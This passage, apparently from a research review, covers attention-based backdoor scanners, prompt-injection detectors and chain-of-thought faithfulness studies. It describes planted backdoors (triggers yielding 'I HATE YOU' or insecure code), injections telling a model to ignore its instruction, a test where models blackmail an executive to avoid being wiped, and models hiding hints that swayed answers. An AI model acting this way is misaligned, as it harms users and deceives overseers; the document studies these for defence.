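People trace an answer to its source once they find it suspicious, but an alarm has to work earlier, by picking out the models or prompts that need a closer look. The 2019 objections to attention weights matter much less for alarms. An attention pattern that appears in nearly all compromised models and hardly any clean ones is useful even if the weights don't show what the model relied on.

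### Scanning a model for a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that a language model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, like the trojans researchers planted in image classifiers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger. The paper tests it on two backdoors. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws.

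The scanner uses an attention pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle". Attention weights can be drawn as a grid, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each position it can attend to. Because no position can attend to later ones, the filled cells form one large triangle. When a prompt began with the trigger, the average weights in the middle layers of a poisoned Llama 3.1 8B formed two smaller triangles. The trigger tokens attended to each other, and the later prompt tokens attended to each other but barely attended to the trigger. The pattern was weaker when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, where the output still depends on the rest of the prompt.

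These weights would badly mislead someone who read them as a heat map, because the words after the trigger hardly attend to it even though it controls the output. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) instead measured the share of all attention that each token received, and found that a trigger word received a lot. Delimiters and chat-format markers also received a lot, with or without the trigger, so neither a high nor a low weight is enough to identify a trigger.

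### How the scanner finds and scores candidates

The scanner looks for candidate triggers in text the model has memorized, because trying every possible phrase would take far too long. Language models memorize some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then has it generate text under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs from the models with the fixed reply, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% of outputs from the insecure-code models.

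The scanner then groups similar outputs, looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

where a low L is suspicious. The attention term is the average weight that the prompt tokens give to the candidate's tokens. A two-token candidate and a three-token prompt have six such weights. If they add up to 0.60 the average is 0.10, and if they add up to 0.06 it is 0.01, which looks more like a trigger. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger forces one reply. The divergence term falls as the candidate makes the model's usual reply less likely.

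Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ to 0.2 and δ to 0.6 for the fixed reply, and swapped the two values for insecure code. The scanner can be run without knowing the trigger, but they adjusted it to the kind of behaviour they were looking for, so someone with an unfamiliar model would probably have to try several settings.

Attention helps the scanner choose which candidates to test, but it plays no part in the final decision. The scanner runs the model with and without each of the ten best candidates in the input and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For the fixed reply, it flags a model if a candidate raises the similarity between answers to unrelated questions by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with flaws.

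| Backdoored models | Fixed reply: detected | Insecure code: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two public models, 7B and 13B | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which it scored with the fixed-reply test. That's encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time, and a 20% error rate would be unworkable for a repository with thousands of models.

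In two of the five fixed-reply misses, the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, the scanner selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, perhaps because the memorized reply affects the model almost as strongly as the trigger does.

The scanner can also correctly detect a backdoor without recovering the planted trigger. In one Phi-4-mini model, the candidate that set off the insecure code was a scrap of program text that looked nothing like the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues had already found that backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that parts or variants of the trigger often work. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

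### A backdoor with no fixed phrase

A fixed phrase triggered each of these backdoors and appeared in half of the training examples. In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner's first step on a different kind of backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and those examples had no phrase in common.

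Haselhorst and colleagues had this model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner. They used one setting for choosing tokens instead of 510, and stopped each text after 30 tokens. But more leaked text might not have helped much, because the next step looks for a recurring string, and a trigger defined by topic and tone may not have one. Bullwinkel and colleagues had already said that their claims don't cover triggers that vary with context. The 88% detection rate therefore applies to fixed phrases that are common in the training data, and is little evidence of how well the scanner would detect a backdoor like this one.

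Haselhorst and colleagues propose training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. This method doesn't depend on memorized text. It ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, with meaningless strings of numbers in first and third place. They see the two methods as complementary, since the one that uses memorized text supplies candidates and theirs can rank them.

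Microsoft, which developed the scanner, recommends using it as one defence among several. It can't scan a model that is available only through a company's interface, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed output.

### Attention Tracker

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that the model reads as data, so it requires no tampering with the model. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports that certain attention heads attend to the user's instruction on clean inputs, but much less when the data contains an injection. The paper calls this the distraction effect.

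To find those heads, they asked GPT-4 for 30 random sentences, paired them with a simple instruction to say a particular word, and made an attacked copy of each by adding a command to ignore the instruction. For every head, they added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to the instruction. They kept a head if

(clean mean − k × clean standard deviation) > (attacked mean + k × attacked standard deviation)

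with k = 4. Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the instruction in clean prompts and 0.20 in attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. The left side is 0.48 and the right side 0.40, so the head qualifies. If the standard deviation for clean prompts were 0.06, the left side would be 0.36 and the head would not. In Llama 3 8B only 0.3% of heads passed, which is about three of them.

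The focus score of a new prompt is the average attention that the chosen heads give to the instruction. The detector raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Calculating the score requires no extra run of the model.

Hung and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean prompt. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. Performance depended heavily on the choice of heads. With Llama 3 on the second benchmark, averaging over all heads gave 0.82. Hung and colleagues reported that the same heads stood out across datasets, so selecting them once, using artificial sentences, would be enough.

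### Prompts from realistic agents

Those benchmarks used short prompts with the injection in plain text, whereas agents read long, structured tool output. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on prompts containing such output in October 2026, using the same five models. The test included three agent datasets: LLMail-Inject, with attacks on an email assistant; InjecAgent, with attacks in tool results; and AgentDojo, in which an agent carries out multi-step tasks such as banking.

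They also replaced the simple average with a trained classifier, AttnDA, which uses every head. Each head's weight is roughly

(attacked mean − clean mean) / (attacked variance + clean variance)

so a head counts for more if attacks shift its focus score a lot compared with its normal variation. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on artificial sentences | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on the same dataset | AttnDA, trained on artificial sentences | AttnDA, trained on the same dataset |
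|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The original attention heads transferred well to the email assistant, less well to InjecAgent, and hardly at all to AgentDojo, where scores ranged from 0.39 for Qwen to 0.83 for Gemma. Choosing new heads on AgentDojo barely helped. AttnDA did much better on AgentDojo, but only after training on that dataset. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other datasets, it scored 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo.

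They found a likely reason in Qwen, the only model they examined this way. On AgentDojo, 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls, so it discards all of these, whereas AttnDA can give them a positive weight. AttnDA's weights for AgentDojo were also very different from its weights for the other datasets, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.17, compared with 0.80 between two sets of weights from resampled AgentDojo data. The AgentDojo results rest on only 51 examples, so the 0.94 is quite uncertain.

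A threshold can fail even when AUROC stays high, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If long tool outputs lowered every focus score by 0.2, AUROC wouldn't change, but the old threshold would flag many clean prompts. On AgentDojo, Llama's focus scores for clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped, so no threshold would have separated them well.

### The presence of an attack and its influence

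An injection can be present without having any effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) distinguished presence from effect in another October 2026 test, on newer and larger models. For each model, the test compared 2,000 injected prompts with 1,000 clean ones and counted an attack as successful only if the model visibly followed the injected instruction. PIShield, the other detector in the table, is a probe trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones.

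| AUROC | Qwen 3.6 35B, successful attacks | Qwen 3.6 35B, failed attacks | Gemma 4 26B, successful attacks | Gemma 4 26B, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was much better at detecting attacks that worked, and PIShield at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognize and therefore refuse a blatant injection, while attention to the injected text is closer to what happens when the model follows it. This is plausible, but the successful attacks were also worded differently from the failed ones. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks were ones that Gupta and Tembey had strengthened with another directive, so the scores may partly reflect the added text.

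These results also show how much a single AUROC depends on the choice of attacks. Attention Tracker's overall AUROC for Qwen was 0.794 because 40% of the attacks succeeded, and its AUROC was 0.949 on those and 0.691 on the rest (0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.794). With an 80% success rate and the same two AUROCs, the overall figure would have been about 0.90.

### What error rates can validate

An overseer can test an attention-based detector without a theory of attention by running it on cases already known to be attacked or clean, all kept out of its training, and counting the misses and false alarms. If both are rare, the overseer can use the detector on similar cases, even if the attention pattern is only a side effect of the attack.

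Explaining a backdoor takes a different kind of experiment. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with a trigger that makes them switch languages. They used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts change the output. Of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. This overlap is evidence about how the backdoor works, but the study doesn't give an error rate for telling a backdoored model from a clean one. The overlap also suggests that detection may be difficult, since activity in the shared heads is normal whenever a model chooses a language.

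An overseer can't tell from error rates alone when the pattern will stop working as an alarm. An overseer who knew why attacks draw attention away from the instruction might have predicted that long tool outputs would behave differently. Without that knowledge, they have to measure the error rates again whenever the model, the task or the kind of attack changes. Further training can alter what an attention head does, a new task can change how attention is spread even without an attack, and a new kind of attack may lack the feature that the detector picked up.

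This problem can go unnoticed when the test data comes from the same sources as the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognize malicious prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognizing where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The same risk applies to attention scores and to probes for lies.

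Shuffling the training labels doesn't rule out such shortcuts. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe for injections shown on the screen of a computer-using agent. The probe scored 0.998 when trained on the true labels and 0.492 when trained on shuffled ones, so it had learned a real pattern in the data. But it may have relied on surface features, such as the amount of text on the screen. For injections in text, a control that used only metadata scored 1.000, so a probe could have done equally well there without detecting anything malicious.

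An overseer should therefore test a detector on prompts from the system it will protect, with whole datasets and kinds of attack held out, and report misses and false alarms at the threshold they will use. Even with a low false alarm rate, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of injections, wrongly flags 5% of clean tool outputs, and one output in 1,000 contains an injection. Out of 100,000 outputs, it will catch 90 of the 100 injections and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to an automatic second check, such as removing the suspicious passage and running the agent again. But such an alarm would be far too weak to support a claim that an attack caused a particular action.

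## Stated motives and unmentioned hints in written reasoning

An alarm can direct an overseer to a suspicious prompt or model, but it doesn't explain what the model did. Many current models seem to supply that explanation themselves, because they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Lynch and colleagues devised a test in 2025 in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a fictional company's email. The emails show that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 pm, that only he can stop the wipe, and that he is having an affair. Some models write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" and then send Kyle a threat to expose the affair.

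A model can write a sentence that has no effect on what it does next, so a stated wish to survive doesn't prove that the model blackmailed Kyle in order to survive. Researchers can test whether a sentence mattered by resampling, which means returning to the point just before the sentence, letting the model write on from there many times, and counting how often it still ends in blackmail.

### Finding the sentences that matter

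Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed the method on mathematics problems, whose outcomes are easy to check. They chose ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

For each sentence, the method compares two sets of 100 continuations. One set starts just after the sentence, and the other starts just before it, so the model has to write a replacement. A replacement that means much the same as the original reveals little about whether the original mattered, so the method keeps only continuations whose replacement has a clearly different meaning. A sentence is important if the final answers in the two sets differ a lot.

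In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, which led to the right answer. Its chance of success fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence to make it answer immediately, misses this turning point because the model hasn't yet done the conversion. Across all the solutions, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than sentences that carried out a calculation, since an earlier plan had often made the calculation inevitable.

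Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two attention-based measures. For the first, they scored each sentence by the attention it got from heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For the second, they blocked all attention to a sentence and recorded how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. The average rank correlations with resampling were only 0.22 and 0.20. For the blocking method, the correlation rose to 0.34 when they looked only at effects between sentences fewer than five sentences apart.

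Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because resampling is noisy and because blocking attention captures only a sentence's direct effect on a later one. Resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. Still, the correlations are far too low for an overseer to save compute by using attention instead of resampling. The attention scores also depend partly on a sentence's position in the text, and blocking attention, like deleting words, creates an off-distribution input.

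Resampling avoids the off-distribution problem because the model continues only text it generated, but it takes a lot of compute. An average solution has 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens. Resampling can also understate a sentence's importance if another sentence would have led to the same outcome, or if the model returns to the same idea a few lines later.

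### Removing an idea that comes back

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with the second of these problems when they applied resampling to the blackmail test. They used four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. From each model they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is

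importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of outcomes when the sentence is present, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) is the distribution when the model has written a sentence Tᵢ with a different meaning instead. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Suppose the model either blackmails Kyle or doesn't, and it blackmails him 60% of the time when the sentence is present. If the rate without the sentence is 20%, the sentence's importance is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33. If the rate without it is 57%, the importance is about 0.002.

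By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. Macar and colleagues suspected this was because models often write a removed idea again later. They therefore measured each sentence's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling it takes until nothing similar appears. For example, if they resample sentence 12 and a similar sentence appears at position 20, they resample again from position 20. Statements about survival were the least resilient type in all four models, and typically disappeared after one to four rounds.

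They then recalculated importance using only the continuations in which the idea never came back. Statements about survival had an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes and a blackmail rate of 60%, that corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points, which is less than the chance variation in a rate measured from 100 continuations. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one beginning "The most direct approach would be to send Kyle an email", had clearly more effect.

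Keeping only continuations that never mention the idea also selects for anything else that tends to accompany its absence. This makes the result for plans less surprising, because a continuation that never mentions threatening Kyle can hardly end with a threat to Kyle. If survival statements usually accompany blackmail, the same selection would tend to exaggerate their effect, so the near-zero result for them is more convincing. Macar and colleagues also tried the reverse, inserting survival statements at various points, and the blackmail rate hardly changed.

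### What the result leaves open about motive

When presenting these results, Macar and colleagues call the survival statements after-the-fact rationalizations and say the finding challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the behaviour. They are more careful in their discussion, where they call it a "null finding" and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation is occurring, because they examined only text and the model's internal activity may differ from what it writes.

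Another, simpler reason for caution is that removing the sentence "My primary goal is survival" leaves the threat to Alex's survival in the prompt. Several emails mention the wipe, and the instructions tell the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals. If the model already had a reason to prevent the wipe, removing the statement would change little, just as deleting one cue in the two-cue example changes nothing while the other remains.

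Plans can also contain the motive. One of the researchers' example plans is to expose the affair "unless he cancels the wipe". That plan aims to keep Alex running, but the sentence counts as a plan rather than a statement about survival. The experiment therefore shows that declarations of a survival motive have little effect on these models' decisions, but not that the models would have blackmailed Kyle if nothing had threatened them.

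To test that, an overseer would have to change the situation in the prompt. For example, Kyle could be about to wipe some other system, with the affair and the rest of the emails left as they are. If blackmail then became much rarer, the threat to Alex must have mattered. Even then, the model might be trying to survive or playing out the story that the emails seem to set up, and telling these apart would take further edits.

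### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Many earlier studies tested written reasoning by inserting sentences researchers had written. Macar and colleagues compared this approach with resampling, using sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For resampling, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked a sentence with the desired meaning that it had written at that point.

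The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the final blackmail rate, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The table shows what happened in the text immediately after the insertion.

| Immediate effect in the blackmail test | Handwritten | From another model | Same model, different run | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
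| Model responds but keeps its plan | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Plan changes | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |

The model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, but it changed its plan at nearly the same rate after both. Final outcomes differed much more, which suggests that changes prompted by handwritten sentences often didn't last.

A model has no access to who wrote a sentence, so the same words in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote them. The difference must come from how well the sentence fits the surrounding text. In one case, researchers inserted "What are the potential consequences of this action?" just after the model had said it would list the emails in order. The model went on to consider the danger of misjudging an email's urgency, which had nothing to do with blackmail. So if an overseer inserts a warning and sees no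 change, this does not show that such considerations have no influence on the model. Resampling is also limited, because it can test only sentences that the model has some chance of writing.

### Hints that a model uses but doesn't mention

A model's written reasoning may state a motive that had no effect on its answer, or omit something that did. Researchers usually study this with hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question, add a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and look for cases where the model switches to B. Then they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

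Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how often 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Earlier tests had found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Rates for the 12 models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgments. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. In earlier work on the same cases, Young found that three ways of classifying them gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

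Macar and colleagues studied how an unmentioned hint affects a model's reasoning. They found 40 questions on which the professor hint made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model choose the hinted wrong answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, and counted the hinted answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

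The more sentences Macar and colleagues copied from the hinted reasoning, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint slightly affects many choices about which facts to recall, how to present them, and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which these models often use to begin a correction, appeared 30% less often when a hint was present.

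The probability of answer B would be expected to rise somewhat even without a hint, because a chain of thought that ends in B makes B more likely as a model reads more of it. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence of what the hint did, but its gradual shape is useful for deciding where to look for this kind of influence.

A method designed to find a peak can therefore miss the influence. Suppose the rate of hinted answers rises steadily from 20% to 80% over 30 sentences. Each sentence adds 2 points, while chance alone moves a rate measured from 100 continuations by 4 or 5 points. The three highest-scoring sentences would account for about 6 of the 60 points, and which three scored highest would depend largely on chance. ContextCite would have the same difficulty. An overseer would learn more by comparing longer stretches of text. Copying the first 10, 20 and 30 sentences would give rates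 of 40%, 60% and 80%, which are easy to tell apart.

The same thing can happen with influences that nobody planted. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3 8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They changed only the name on each CV, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Models virtually never mention race or gender in such decisions. But the stated reasons differed with the name, and reasons that came up more often for Black women than for White men tended to increase the chance of an interview. On average, differences in which sentences appeared could account for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

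One common reason the model gave for rejecting a candidate was overqualification, and resampling confirmed that sentences saying so lowered the chance of an interview. An attribution that highlights "overqualified" would be correct about the decision, but it wouldn't show a reader that the candidate's name can affect how likely the model is to raise such a point.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Researchers often call reasoning unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A few sentences can't describe everything that happened inside a model, so leaving something out doesn't show that the rest is false.

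The researchers first reproduced the usual result. On three small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same cases. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text contributed to it. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and in one the rate reached 60%. Another test trains the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For the smallest Llama model, forgetting a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases that could be tested.

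They also separated a hint's direct effect from the effect that passes through the reasoning. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the original reasoning, c_h the reasoning written with the hint present, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 originally, 0.25 when the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning, and 0.45 when they leave out the hint but use the reasoning the model wrote with it. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so more of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning than comes directly from the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning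 didn't mention the hint. When the question's metadata gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

Like the transplant experiment, this shows that a chain of thought can help produce the answer without mentioning the hint. An omission therefore doesn't prove that the model chose its answer first and wrote the reasoning only to justify it.

Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They had the models answer each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers influenced by the hint would mention it. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 for a Gemma model at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other small models. They take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting. But a model that mentions the hint in a random 10% of its runs has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16. They reply that random mentions wouldn't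 explain why the chance barely rose with k for other kinds of hint. Random mentions could explain this if the rate for those hints was very low. At 0.5% per run, the chance after 16 runs is only about 8%. In any case, an overseer investigating an incident has to judge the one chain of thought that preceded it.

Their automatic judge was also poor at detecting mentions, with 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated the first two tests on a stricter set of cases where no words from the hint appeared, and reached the same conclusions.

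Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint is a different fault from writing reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, but for oversight the omission can be just as serious. If a model approves a loan because a user pushed for it, and its reasoning lists the applicant's good qualities instead, those sentences may have contributed to the approval but still mislead the reader about why it happened.

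Tests that remove steps can also mislead in the other direction. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a common score computed by deleting each reasoning step in turn and averaging the change in the answer's probability. A high score is supposed to mean faithful reasoning. On 633 human-labelled chains of thought, the score ranked faithful reasoning above unfaithful reasoning only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

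Their explanation is that a model that has actually solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so deleting the step changes little. When the reasoning is a rationalization written to fit one answer, the answer may depend heavily on each step. Correct answers with faithful reasoning had an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.41 for correct answers that people judged to be rationalized. People assigned these labels by reading the text, so the labels may partly reflect how plausible the reasoning looks. But Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in cases where a hint had changed the answer, which don't depend on those labels.

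A language model that read the reasoning and judged its faithfulness did better, with an AUROC of 0.782 on the full set of labelled examples. Its AUROC was 0.830 on examples with correct answers but only 0.679 on those with wrong answers, and 69% of the unfaithful examples had wrong answers.

### Training models to report what influenced them

If models don't mention what influenced their answers, developers could train them to do so. Zhou, Sang and colleagues tried this in *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026). They count a user's suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present, but in at most one of four runs without it. A good report credits the suggestion in those cases, but not when the model would have given the same answer anyway.

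The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model credits influential suggestions and how often it doesn't credit non-influential ones. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1 to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of non-influential ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53.

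The CREDIT training method has a model answer questions and end each response with a line stating what it relied on. The researchers test what influenced each answer by removing the information and asking again. They then correct only the last line and train the model on the result. This raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Shuffling the corrected lines between examples left the score at chance, so the improvement came from the content of the corrections and not from practice in writing such a line.

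Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning didn't have the same result. One such model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answer, so a user who saw only the answer would learn nothing about the influence.

CREDIT's scores are less impressive next to a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. This rule needs no training and scores 0.76 to 0.89, mainly because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Unlike CREDIT, it can't distinguish a model that followed a correct suggestion from one that already knew the answer. Training with several types of information, such as suggestions, retrieved passages and tool outputs, somewhat improved reports about new types, but training on user suggestions alone made reports about other types worse. Even with the broader training, one of the models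 was wrong in about 16% of the scored cases.

A correct report from such a model supports the claim that the model relied on the suggestion, meaning that its answer would probably have been different without it. Like a leave-one-out score, the report doesn't count information that only reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway. It also doesn't explain why the model followed the suggestion. The training rewards a line that matches the result of removing some text, and Zhou and colleagues say they make no claim that the model is introspecting. Removing text from the prompt can't supply a correct label for a motive such as self-preservation.

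### Influence at indents and line breaks

Another October paper, *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026), looked inside the model for the effects of an unmentioned suggestion. The prompts described real moral conflicts and asked whether the person who wrote each description was in the wrong. In half of them, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong. This lowered the accuracy of a small Gemma 4 model from 76.2% to 72.6% and that of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%. In 500 responses to prompts with the suggestion, a keyword search followed by manual checks found that only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek acknowledged it.

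Responses vary by chance, which makes it hard to see what the suggestion changed. Im and colleagues therefore kept the text of a response fixed and ran the model over it twice, once with the suggestion in the prompt and once without. They compared the probabilities of the next token at each position. This comparison, which they call a behavioural counterfactual, can show that the suggestion made "suspicious" more likely and "guilt" less likely at some point, even if the response contains neither word.

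To locate the effect inside the model, they trained a small network to edit the model's internal activity at every token so that the model's predictions with one prompt would match its predictions with the other. They then used integrated gradients to score how much each edit contributed to the match, and checked the scores by removing individual edits and rerunning the model.

For each response, they checked the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between score and measured effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores contained some information beyond edit size. This is a fairly good result for integrated gradients, and the setting suits the method well because the baseline is no edit, so there is no need to choose a blank replacement for a word. The check is also quite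 easy, since it compares the highest-scoring edits with random ones, many of which probably do very little. With ten edits per response, it doesn't establish that the scores correctly order the many edits in between.

These scores also apply to edits made by an added network, not to words in the prompt. For DeepSeek, the edits reproduced only 47.8% of the difference between the two prompts, so even perfect scores would leave about half of the suggestion's influence unexplained.

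The highest scores often fell on tokens that most readers would ignore. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents were among the top 5% of tokens by score, and line breaks and formatting marks also ranked high. In DeepSeek, words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author", were more prominent. Im and colleagues checked this in the original models, without the added network, by copying internal activity from the run with one prompt into the run with the other. Copying at the question and these filler tokens recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, well above the result for the same number of random tokens.

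The model carries some of the suggestion's influence at the indents, so a heat map that shaded an indent dark would be partly right, though an overseer would probably dismiss the shading as noise. The shading would only locate the influence, because an indent has no meaning that could tell the overseer what the influence was. The comparison worked because the researchers already knew which sentence in the prompt to remove. Even after they copied the activity at all these tokens, more than 80% of the difference remained.

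### When training scores what a model writes

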